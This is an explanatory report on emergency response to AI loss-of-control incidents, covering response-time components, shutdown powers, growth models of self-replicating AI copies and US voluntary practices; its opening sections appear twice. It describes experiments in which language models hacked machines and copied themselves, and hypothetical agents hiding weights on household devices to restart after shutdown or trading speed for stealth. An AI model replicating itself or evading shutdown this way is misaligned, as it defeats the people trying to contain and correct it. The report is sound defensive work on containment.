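# Advance plans, standing powers and exercises for fast response to AI incidents

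## The steps between an outbreak and its containment, and four ways to shorten them

Emergency response to an AI incident begins once an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, which researchers call a loss-of-control incident. Most work on AI safety aims to prevent such incidents. A newer and much smaller literature covers how to stop one already under way, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found that the most relevant work had appeared within the previous year. Speed matters most when the system can copy itself, because the copies keep making more copies while responders are still working out what is happening.

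Experiments have already produced parts of such a case. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a language model broke into one machine after another across three continents, and for this kind of spread "there is no single off switch". In October 2026 William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, safety researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests with much cheaper equipment. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, they linked fifteen Android television boxes into one very slow machine that could run a large AI model. They also ran a model named GLM-5.2 in a simulated network of eight computers, where it copied itself to all eight in four of five tries and to seven in the other. The other models they tried failed almost every time. The network was simplified, with some security removed, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate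 across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) noted, and the tests showed no spread through commercial data centres. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", Zhou and Freeman wrote.

Suppose one did exist. Some copies run on machines the agents have rented from cloud companies in two countries, others on hijacked television boxes and office servers in a dozen more. The copies find each other through a web address registered somewhere else. Switching off any one machine leaves the rest running, and nobody owns all the machines or even has a list of them.

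### Detection, attribution, decision and action

The response time of an incident runs from its start to its containment, the point at which it has stopped growing. It has four parts:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + action

Clean-up after containment can last far longer. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained system may survive, provided it can no longer operate freely, but he warns against relaxing too early. An agent might hide pieces of its weights (the numbers that make up a model) on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model once the emergency measures end. A fast response therefore limits the damage but doesn't guarantee that the incident is over.

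Detection ends when someone who could act on the incident knows that something is wrong. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends on tests before a model's release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. When people download a model and run it themselves, there may be no monitoring at all.

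Attribution means working out what is causing the incident and whose system it is, and it may show that no AI was involved. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks, and that investigators pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The opposite error is also possible. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its own test agents were involved.

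Attribution also requires responders to "find out which physical hardware a rogue AI system is running on" (*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, 2025), which may be a few known data centres or scattered personal computers. If they skip this work, they may shut down too much. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, lists excessive system-wide suspension among the results of not knowing how far an incident extends.

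The decision step runs from knowing about an incident to ordering a response. A slow decision can use up all the time saved in the earlier steps. On 27 June 2026, according to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an alert reached OpenAI's duty engineers, who linked the unusual traffic to a set of security tests and let the tests run on. Somani and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of AI companies contain no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Decision-makers also hesitate because containment itself can do damage. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre, Class 1 closes cloud regions or cuts networks, and Class 2 switches off power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably harm billions of people. More severe measures need authorisation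 from more senior people, who take time to find and persuade.

Action means carrying out the order. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a developer following them should cut off the agent automatically, suspend similar runs if the case is serious, disable the passwords and access keys the agent may have used, and rebuild the affected systems from verified copies. All of these steps take place within one company. Once the agents are on other people's machines, containing them requires a takedown, which means removing a hostile or runaway system from the machines, accounts or domain names it uses. The speed of a takedown depends on how quickly people outside the company cooperate.

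The four parts can be added together only if they happen in sequence. A good engineer may disconnect a machine before knowing whose software is on it. Gruetzemacher recommends building this shortcut into systems as circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt share trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They remove attribution and human decision from the sequence, but they also trip on false alarms, so he considers them generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, where a mistaken shutdown would itself be a catastrophe.

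### Who can stop what

Several kinds of organisation hold a switch, and each switch reaches only part of the incident.

| Who | What they can stop | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own training and test runs, the model it hosts, the accounts and keys that give access to it | Copies of the weights running on anyone else's machines |
| Cloud company | Rented machines and the accounts behind them | Other providers' machines and hijacked private ones |
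| Registrar (a company that registers domain names) | A domain name through which agents communicate or fetch files | Agents that connect directly or switch to another name |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from an infected machine, or a customer's whole connection | Other operators' customers; the machine itself keeps running |
| Court | Nothing by its own hand: it orders companies to act or authorises police to seize equipment | People and machines outside its jurisdiction |
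| Government | Companies under its law, where a statute gives it the power; in the extreme, networks or electricity | Machines abroad, unless another government helps |

The developer may be the least useful, though most people think of it first. It cannot shut down a model whose weights anyone can download, such as the Gemma model that Zhou and Freeman ran on their television boxes. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if a dangerous model of that sort were small enough to run on an unmonitored group of computers, stopping people from using it could become effectively impossible.

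Cloud companies are in a stronger position. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down a system is technically fairly simple while it exists only in data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a system has broken free but still depends on computers that responders can identify. This period is the main reason to respond quickly. While it lasts, one or two companies can end the incident by closing accounts. Later, hundreds of owners have to act, and some of them will not know that their machine is infected.

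Network operators can still act at that stage. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers look for unusual traffic and quarantine the homes it comes from. But nobody has the job of bringing all these organisations together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "absence of convening authority" and infers that, once a self-copying population is at large, no party can enforce a shutdown across all of it. A government can come closest, but almost nobody would want to use its most drastic options. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND review by Michael Vermeer of two such options, trying to shut down the global internet and using high-altitude nuclear-style electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground.

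## The steps between an outbreak and its containment, and four ways to shorten them

Emergency response to AI incidents covers what people do once an AI system has begun to act outside the control of those responsible for it, which researchers call a loss-of-control incident. Most work on AI safety aims to prevent such incidents. A newer and much smaller literature covers how to stop one already under way. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found that the most relevant work had appeared within the previous year. Speed matters most where the system can copy itself, because the copies keep multiplying while responders are still finding out what is happening.

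Experiments have already produced parts of such a case. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a language model broke into one machine after another across three continents, a kind of spread for which "there is no single off switch". In October 2026 William Zhou and Daniel Freeman, safety researchers at Anthropic, published tests with much cheaper equipment. According to NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, they linked fifteen Android television boxes into one very slow machine that could run a large AI model. They also ran a model named GLM-5.2 in a simulated network of eight computers, where it copied itself to all eight in four of five tries and to seven in the other. The other models they tried failed almost every time. The network was simplified and lacked some normal security, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home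 devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) noted, and the tests did not demonstrate spread through commercial data centres. Zhou and Freeman wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Suppose one did exist. Some copies run on machines the agents have rented from cloud companies in two countries, and others on hijacked television boxes and office servers in a dozen others. They find each other through a web address registered in yet another country. Switching off any one machine leaves the rest running, and nobody owns all the machines or has a list of them.

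### Detection, attribution, decision and action

The response time of an incident runs from its start to its containment, the point at which it has stopped growing. It has four parts:

response time = detection + attribution + decision + action

Clean-up follows containment and can take far longer. A fast response limits the damage but does not guarantee that the incident is over. Gruetzemacher accepts that a contained system may survive, provided it can no longer operate freely, but he warns against relaxing too early. An agent might hide pieces of its weights (the numbers that make up a model) on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model once the emergency measures end.

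Detection ends when someone able to act on the incident knows that something is wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that detection depends on tests before a model's release and on developers' own monitoring, with little checking by outsiders. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. When people download a model and run it themselves, there may be no monitoring at all.

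Attribution means working out what is causing the incident and whose system it is. The cause may turn out not to be AI. When outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reported that Mullin himself was 98 per cent certain the outages were not cyberattacks, and that the explanations that emerged were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. There can also be confusion when AI is involved. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its test agents were involved.

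Attribution also requires responders to find out which hardware a rogue system is running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates this task as anything from easy, if the system is in a few known data centres, to effectively impossible. Responders who skip it may shut down more than necessary. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, lists excessive system-wide suspension among the possible results of failing to grasp how far an incident extends.

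The decision step is the time between knowing about an incident and ordering a response. A slow decision can cancel all the time saved in earlier steps. On 27 June 2026, according to Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an alert reached OpenAI's duty engineers, who linked the unusual traffic to a set of security tests and let the tests continue. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. People also hesitate because containment can itself do damage. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 affects at most one data centre. Class 1 closes cloud regions or cuts networks. Class 2 switches off power and other critical infrastructure, which would probably harm billions of people. Each rise in severity requires authorisation from a higher level, and senior people take time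 to find and persuade.

Action means carrying out the order. In October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a developer following them should cut off the agent automatically, suspend similar runs if the case is serious, disable the passwords and access keys the agent may have used, and rebuild the affected systems from verified copies. All of these steps take place within one company. Once the agents are on other people's machines, the work becomes a takedown, which means removing a hostile or runaway system from the machines, accounts or domain names it uses. The speed of a takedown depends on how quickly people outside the company cooperate.

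The time to containment is the sum of the four parts only if they happen in sequence. A good engineer may disconnect a machine before knowing whose software is on it. Gruetzemacher recommends building this shortcut into systems as circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt share trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. A circuit breaker removes attribution and human decision from the sequence. But it also trips on false alarms, so he considers it generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, where a mistaken shutdown would itself be a catastrophe.

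### Who can stop what

Several kinds of organisation hold a switch, and each switch reaches only part of the incident.

| Who | What they can stop | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its own training and test runs, the model it hosts, the accounts and keys that give access to it | Copies of the weights running on anyone else's machines |
| Cloud company | Rented machines and the accounts behind them | Other providers' machines and hijacked private ones |
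| Registrar (a company that registers domain names) | A domain name through which agents communicate or fetch files | Agents that connect directly or switch to another name |
| Network operator | Traffic to and from an infected machine, or a customer's whole connection | Other operators' customers; the machine itself keeps running |
| Court | Nothing by its own hand: it orders companies to act or authorises police to seize equipment | People and machines outside its jurisdiction |
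| Government | Companies under its law, where a statute gives it the power; in the extreme, networks or electricity | Machines abroad, unless another government helps |

The developer may be the least useful party to turn to, though it is the first that comes to mind. It cannot shut down a model whose weights anyone can download, such as the Gemma model that Zhou and Freeman ran on their television boxes. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if a dangerous model of this kind were small enough to run on an unmonitored group of computers, it could become effectively impossible to prevent people from running it.

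Cloud companies are in a stronger position. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, shutting down a system that exists only in data centres is technically fairly simple, but becomes much harder once the system has spread to personal computers. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. This period is much of the reason to act quickly, because one or two companies may still be able to end the incident by closing accounts. Later, ending it requires the help of hundreds of computer owners, some of whom will not know that their machines are infected.

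Network operators can still act at that stage. Zhou and Freeman suggest that internet providers look for unusual traffic and quarantine the homes it comes from. But nobody has the job of bringing all these organisations together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the "absence of convening authority" and concludes that no party can enforce a shutdown across a self-copying population once it is at large. A government comes closest, but almost nobody would want to use its most drastic instruments. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND review of two of them: trying to shut down the global internet, and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground.

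### The four measures

A playbook is a response plan, written in advance, that sets out who does what, and in which order, when a stated trigger occurs. The trigger is an observable condition, such as an agent copying model weights to an outside address. Playbooks mainly shorten the time needed to decide, because people have already debated the options. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, wants every organisation to draw up a "containment decision tree" showing what it can isolate without breaking its business and the harm that doing nothing could cause. He adds that the teams that respond well "aren't faster" and simply did the work earlier. That is a practitioner's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that a better response is always quicker.

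The wording of a trigger affects how quickly a company can respond. The American practices of October 2026 define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions an outside attacker provokes, for instance by planting instructions in text the agent reads, count as instructed and so fall outside the definition. A company that used this definition as its trigger would have to establish the cause of an incident before its playbook took effect. A trigger based on what the agent is visibly doing avoids that delay.

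A playbook saves little time if an engineer must still phone a sleeping executive for approval. A standing authority removes that call because it is a legal or organisational power that exists before the crisis and needs no new approval. The relevant kind for speed is a delegated shutdown authority, which lets a named person or an automatic process below the top of the organisation switch a system off. This cuts decision time, almost to nothing where the process is automatic. Clear responsibilities help less. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) urged the US government to settle which agency handles which part of an AI emergency, which would show who ought to decide without necessarily giving anyone the power to switch a system off. Delegation also has risks, since a junior person can make the wrong decision, and someone who expects blame for a false alarm may not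 use the switch.

Standing contacts are named, tested, round-the-clock channels between organisations that must act together. They should shorten attribution, because the evidence is usually split among organisations. The victim has records of the break-in, the developer has records of what its agents did, and the cloud company knows who rented the machine. They should also shorten action, because a cloud company that knows the caller can close an account without first checking whether the request is fraudulent. Wasil and colleagues proposed a government hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency.

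Information sharing and incident reporting are easily mistaken for a standing contact. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, describes information sharing as an ongoing exchange of safety knowledge in several directions, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither obliges anyone to answer a call at night and disconnect a machine. As The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, puts it, "Reporting is not response". Victims are also easy to leave out. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga estimated that about half of the AI-agent incidents disclosed in recent months had reached an outside party, while the October practices are mainly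 for the organisations that train and test the agents. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, but the point about the audience is sound, and a channel that omits victims will do little to help with attribution.

Exercises are meant to improve every step. In a tabletop exercise, the people who would respond to an incident talk through a scenario without operating real systems. Other drills use the real alarms, accounts and telephone numbers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to interpret the attack, discuss courses of action and recommend one to the president. Such a discussion can reveal that two departments each expect the other to act, but only a drill on real systems can show how long a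 cloud company takes to close ten thousand accounts. Either kind of exercise shortens response time only if somebody repairs the faults it uncovers.

These measures help least with detection. A playbook or a shutdown power is useful only after somebody has noticed the incident, and a standing contact helps with detection only when an outsider notices it first.

### Why a saving is hard to prove

Large emergencies are rare and no two are alike, so it is hard to tell how much preparation speeds up a response. If one country stops a computer worm in six hours and another needs three days for a different worm, the difference may be due to the worms. Prepared places are often richer, with better laboratories, newer equipment and more engineers on night duty, so they might have responded quickly without any plan. Simple comparisons can also make preparation look worse than it is, because organisations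 that suffer many attacks have more reason to prepare. And a plan that works well may stop an incident so early that nobody records it as an emergency.

The start of an incident is also hard to date. Nobody marks the first unauthorised action when it happens, so investigators reconstruct the time afterwards, and the result depends on how thoroughly they search. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and in July 2026 described three incidents in which Claude had caused security breaches. In August, staff found and scanned a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and discovered a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Had it stopped after the first search, its record would have omitted the January incident and its detection times would have looked better. A developer that investigates thoroughly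 can therefore appear slower to detect incidents than a less thorough one.

For these reasons, the total length of an emergency is poor evidence about any single measure. The time taken by one step is better evidence, provided that someone has timed the same step without the measure. For example, a study could measure the hours between a confirmed break-in and the order to disconnect, and compare firms where the duty engineer has the power to shut systems down with similar firms where the engineer has to ask. Assigning that power at random would make the comparison stronger, because firms that already have it may be richer or better run. Neither the number of faults found in an exercise nor the participants' belief that it helped would show that the exercise shortened a step.

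Zhou and Freeman cite a comparison that comes close, from the clean-up of Mirai, malicious software that used infected home routers and security cameras to flood websites with traffic. Where internet providers quarantined infected homes and notified the customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, against 74% where customers received no notice. A provider that published only the 92% would have overstated the effect of the measure, since most infections disappeared without it. The figures cover only the action step, for homes the providers had already identified, and Mirai could not work out unfamiliar devices for itself, which Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator to do.

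## What each hour of delay costs, according to growth models

Comparisons like the Mirai one are scarce, so the usual argument for a fast response rests on arithmetic. If a population of copies doubles at a steady pace, its size after a response time T is

N(T) = N0 × 2^(T/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start and d is the doubling time, in the same unit as T.

In a hypothetical outbreak, the number of copies starts at 100 and doubles every 2 days. Responders need 4 days to detect the outbreak, 3 to attribute it, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to act. They contain it on day 10, after five doublings, with 3,200 copies running. A shutdown authority that removed the decision step would allow containment on day 8, with 1,600 copies running. Halving the detection time through better monitoring would have the same effect.

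An hour saved in detection prevents as many copies as an hour saved in a later step, because either one ends the growth an hour sooner. In the example, that removes the last hour, which adds about 46 copies, rather than the first, which adds one or two. A day saved in any step cuts the final count by 29%, so the steps differ only in how much time can be saved, and the longest step has the most. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. With 10 days of detection instead of 4, the example ends with 25,600 copies, and removing the decision step entirely still leaves 12,800. This limits what playbooks, shutdown powers and standing contacts can achieve, since they do least to speed up detection.

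The formula probably understates the value of saving time early, because it sets the action step at one day regardless of the number of accounts. Closing 3,200 accounts is likely to take longer than closing 1,600, so a faster start would also shorten that step.

Far more depends on the doubling time. The table keeps the 100 copies and the 10-day response and varies only d.

| Doubling time | Copies at day 10 | Copies at day 8, without the decision step |
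|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | about 105 million | about 6.6 million |
| 1 day | 102,400 | 25,600 |
| 2 days | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 4 days | 566 | 400 |
| 7 days | 269 | 221 |

Saving the same two days prevents 94% of the copies in the first row and 18% in the last. So anyone who claims that a measure is very valuable because it saves two days is also assuming something about d, often without saying so.

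### Takedowns that responders must repeat

A real takedown, unlike the one in the example so far, misses some copies, and the remaining copies keep multiplying. If the population doubles every d days and a round of takedowns every t days removes a fraction f of the copies, each cycle multiplies the population by (1 − f) × 2^(t/d). The population shrinks only if this factor is below 1. With a doubling time of 2 days and a round every 4 days, the population quadruples between rounds, so each round must remove more than 75% of the copies.

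Cleanup is slow if each round removes barely enough copies to shrink the population. In the example with 3,200 copies, removing 70% in the first round leaves 960, which grow to 3,840 by the time responders return. If each round removes 80%, the population shrinks by a fifth per cycle and takes almost four months to fall below a single copy, compared with four weeks at 90%.

The more often responders return, the less they need to remove each time to break even. The break-even fraction is 29% with a daily round, 50% with a round every 2 days, and more than 99% with a round every two weeks. A modest takedown repeated daily can therefore work better than a thorough one that takes two weeks to arrange. This is a good argument for standing contacts, since daily rounds need a cloud company that already knows the caller.

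In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) treat the same balance as a continuous process. In each period an agent tries to set up new agents, for instance by stealing access keys or hacking a server. It succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents on average. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired credentials or exhausted budgets, and takedowns raise μ. The population grows only if κq exceeds μ, or equivalently if q exceeds μ/κ.

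The paper's main result is that when agents work together and larger groups are better at breaking into machines, the population has a critical size. An outbreak that starts below this size fades under ordinary losses. One that starts above it speeds up as it grows, so a formula with a fixed doubling time understates the effect of waiting. In the paper's illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to break even, so it dies out, but the same agents grow without limit once there are more than about 463 of them. A takedown can therefore work without finding every copy if it pushes the population back under the critical size. Steady pressure also helps by raising the critical size. In the same illustration, raising the loss fraction by a quarter lifts it from 463 to about 2,900.

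Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory. They assume that agents never run short of machines to take over and that defenders catch the same share of a large population as of a small one. They do not claim that any existing population is near a critical size, and there is little data to check whether one is. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

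### Deciding whether to trust an alarm

Speed costs something when the alarm is false. Let p be the probability that an outbreak is real, C the cost of a needless shutdown and L the loss that a shutdown avoids if the outbreak is real, after subtracting what the shutdown itself costs. Shutting down risks wasting C with probability 1 − p. Holding back risks L with probability p. Acting pays when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

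p > C / (C + L)

If a needless shutdown costs a company $1 million and a prompt shutdown in a real outbreak saves $99 million, shutting down is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real outbreak is above 1%. The company should accept up to 99 false alarms for each real one. Few engineers on a night shift would shut down a service that earns revenue on a 1% chance if the decision were theirs alone and they had to answer for it.

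If planners write the trigger in advance, the night shift doesn't have to make that judgment while the copies multiply. Planners can look through past alerts and find, for example, that one in fifty of a certain kind would probably turn out to be real. Two per cent is above the threshold, so they write into the playbook that this alert shuts the system down. They can debate C and L beforehand with the lawyers and the finance department.

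The method depends on accurate estimates of both costs. Suppose hospitals use the model to book appointments and a needless shutdown costs $20 million. The correct threshold is then about 17%. An automatic trigger that fires at 2% would waste $19.6 million on average to save $2 million, and would repeat the mistake at every alert. Errors in L are harder to spot because L depends on the growth rate. Planners who expect the copies to double every week, when they actually double every two days, will set L far too low and wait for evidence that arrives too late. Gruetzemacher's reluctance to automate the shutdown of power grids fits the same inequality. If a needless shutdown costs nine times what a justified one saves, responders should be at least 90% sure before acting.

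*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, a disease-modelling paper, mentions research in which waiting to learn more before using a measure sometimes gives the best expected result, but adds that a fast-growing epidemic leaves effectively no time for this. The same problem arises when copies of an AI system multiply quickly. During a day spent reading logs, their number grows by about 10% if it doubles every week, but quadruples if it doubles every 12 hours.

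### How quickly AI systems have copied themselves

These calculations all need a value for d, but nobody has measured one for AI systems spreading outside the laboratory. The published estimates come from laboratory tests, an informed guess and a work of fiction.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and a chain of three, across four machines, took 2 hours 41 minutes. The hour is a generation time, the time one round of copying takes. It is not a doubling time, because each copy attacked only one further machine and nobody measured how many successors a copy could produce. It would therefore be wrong to assume that copies double every hour, which would turn a single copy into more than 16 million within a day. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which deals with feedback loops in AI development, illustrates the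 difference with two loops that have the same doubling time, one that takes one second and doubles its input and one that takes two seconds and quadruples it.

The doubling time also depends on how often attempts succeed. In separate tests against one target, Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed the chain, produced a working copy in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. A larger Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time on a first machine and 6% on a third. If every copy made one attempt an hour, a 33% success rate would mean a doubling time of about two and a half hours, and 6% about twelve. Even twelve hours is probably too short for real conditions, because the researchers supplied each target's address, planted one easy weakness in it and left out the defences a real company would have. They did not test whether a model could find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, which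 they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to measuring a growth rate. They released a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself between machines) on an isolated network of 33 computers and other devices. The worm used a freely downloadable language model to devise an attack for each machine. Over 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to 20.4 machines on average and went through about five generations. Growing from one machine to about twenty in a week works out to an average doubling time of roughly 1.6 days. The researchers had seeded the network with common weaknesses, which made it easier for the worm to spread. But by the end it had taken over about three-fifths of the machines, leaving fewer to infect, so its early growth was probably faster than the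 average.

For a small model spreading across household devices, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest "a doubling time of days", which is consistent with the two days in the worked example. That figure is a projection for a program that does not yet exist, and their tests stopped some way short of building one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself onto the simulated devices. It ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device through a port that the experimenters had left open. The real television boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. At that speed, a thousand tokens of reasoning take about 43 minutes, and breaking into an unfamiliar device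 may need many thousands.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, told Engadget, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that "it's not full propagation". He expects a real AI botnet to place a small program on each hijacked device and have it take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Zhou and Freeman have not shown that a model can spread in the way they describe. But a small program would also travel much faster than several gigabytes of weights, so the estimate of "days" could be too slow for the design Bailey expects.

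The Rogue Replication Timeline of *AI 2027* is a fictional scenario in which escaped AI systems appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November. If they had started from one copy in July, their number would have doubled about once a week. The 100,000 figure is an assumption, and events have not followed the story.

### Epidemic models of earlier action

Epidemiologists have used models to estimate how many people would have caught a disease if the same measures had come sooner. Dehning and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, fitted a model to the first phase of the epidemic in Germany. They estimated that the virus spread at a rate of 0.41 a day and people recovered at 0.12 a day, so cases doubled about every 2.4 days. They then simulated strict restrictions starting on 16 March, five days earlier and five days later. *Transmission dynamics model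 and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of such models, reports that a five-day shift changed the total number of cases at least threefold. Doubling every 2.4 days for five days gives a factor of a little over four. The two results are fairly close because cases in the fitted model grow almost exponentially in the early weeks of an epidemic.

The review also describes work by Yang and colleagues, who estimated that there would have been 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had started five days earlier and 351,874 if they had started five days later. The ten-day difference multiplied the estimated number of cases by 8.6.

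In their simulations, Dehning and colleagues set the fall in the spreading rate themselves and changed only its date. This assumes that people would have obeyed equally well before the hospitals filled, and that officials would have chosen the same measures with less evidence. The simulations can therefore show how much difference an earlier effective measure makes, but not whether an earlier measure would have been effective.

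In the German model, sudden and gradual restrictions led to fairly similar case numbers, provided both were centred on the same day. If copies of an AI system behave like infections in this respect, a company that closes its regions in stages over four days would do about as well as one that closes them all at once on the second day.

Comparisons of places that acted at different times give less clear results. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* examined how the date of an order related to the time until cases and deaths peaked, and found an overall effect of only about one day. However, regions that issued orders late waited clearly longer for the peak, so the paper proposes a date after which an order may lose much of its effect. It says differences between regions might explain the small average. The study measured the date of the peak, not the number of people infected, so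 it doesn't refute the models. It does suggest that the benefit of acting early is much harder to find in real records than in a simulation.

### Where the formula stops working

The number of machines that can run the model limits growth. The 105 million copies in the first row of the table would need at least that many machines. If only 4,000 machines could host a copy, and growth slowed in proportion as they filled up, the worked example would have about 1,160 copies at day 8 and 1,800 at day 10. Removing the decision step would then prevent about 640 copies rather than 1,600. Between day 18 and day 20 the population would rise by only about 140, so saving two days at that stage would prevent few copies. A fast response matters most while most of the vulnerable machines are still clean, which is also when an outbreak is hardest to notice.

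The agents may also change their behaviour. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports a trade-off between stealth and speed, since sending several gigabytes to each newly infected device leaves a visible trace. A cautious agent could copy itself less often. If its copies doubled every 4 days and defenders therefore took 14 days to notice, the whole response would last 20 days and again end with 3,200 copies. Cutting the two-day decision step would then prevent 29% of them, compared with half in the earlier case. The doubling time may also change during an incident. The worm built by Guan and colleagues read public security advisories as it ran and exploited three weaknesses disclosed after its language model was trained. Each new advisory could therefore give such a worm more machines to attack until their owners install the fix.

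The formula also treats the four steps as independent, but they aren't. Responders who skip the three days of attribution can act on day 7, when 1,131 copies are running, but they may know where only 60% of them are. The remaining 450 or so will have grown to 1,280 by day 10. That is far fewer than the 3,200 that would be running by then if responders had waited, but a full investigation would have ended the incident that day. Acting early is better if responders can find the surviving copies quickly, and worse if those copies have used the warning to hide.

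## The plans and shutdown powers that exist on paper for AI

Whether responders act on day 7 or wait until day 10 depends partly on whether someone has already decided what counts as an emergency, who may give the order and which systems it covers. By the end of 2026, the most detailed plan for AI incidents was American and voluntary, and a bill to create an American shutdown power was still in a House committee. Most of the binding rules, in California, the European Union and China, set deadlines for reporting an incident but leave the company to stop it.

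### Ten voluntary practices

In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend American networks, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

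The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually defined as one that targets a computer system. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both kinds of incident. Control incidents also include an agent making an unauthorised payment or operating machinery without permission. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

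To prepare, a developer should write a control policy that sets out the response to each defined scenario, have software enforce it automatically, and build a way to terminate agents quickly. This is in effect a playbook that includes delegated shutdown authority. The agencies ask developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. An agent must do both to replicate itself, so an attempt at either would be a good trigger for the planned response.

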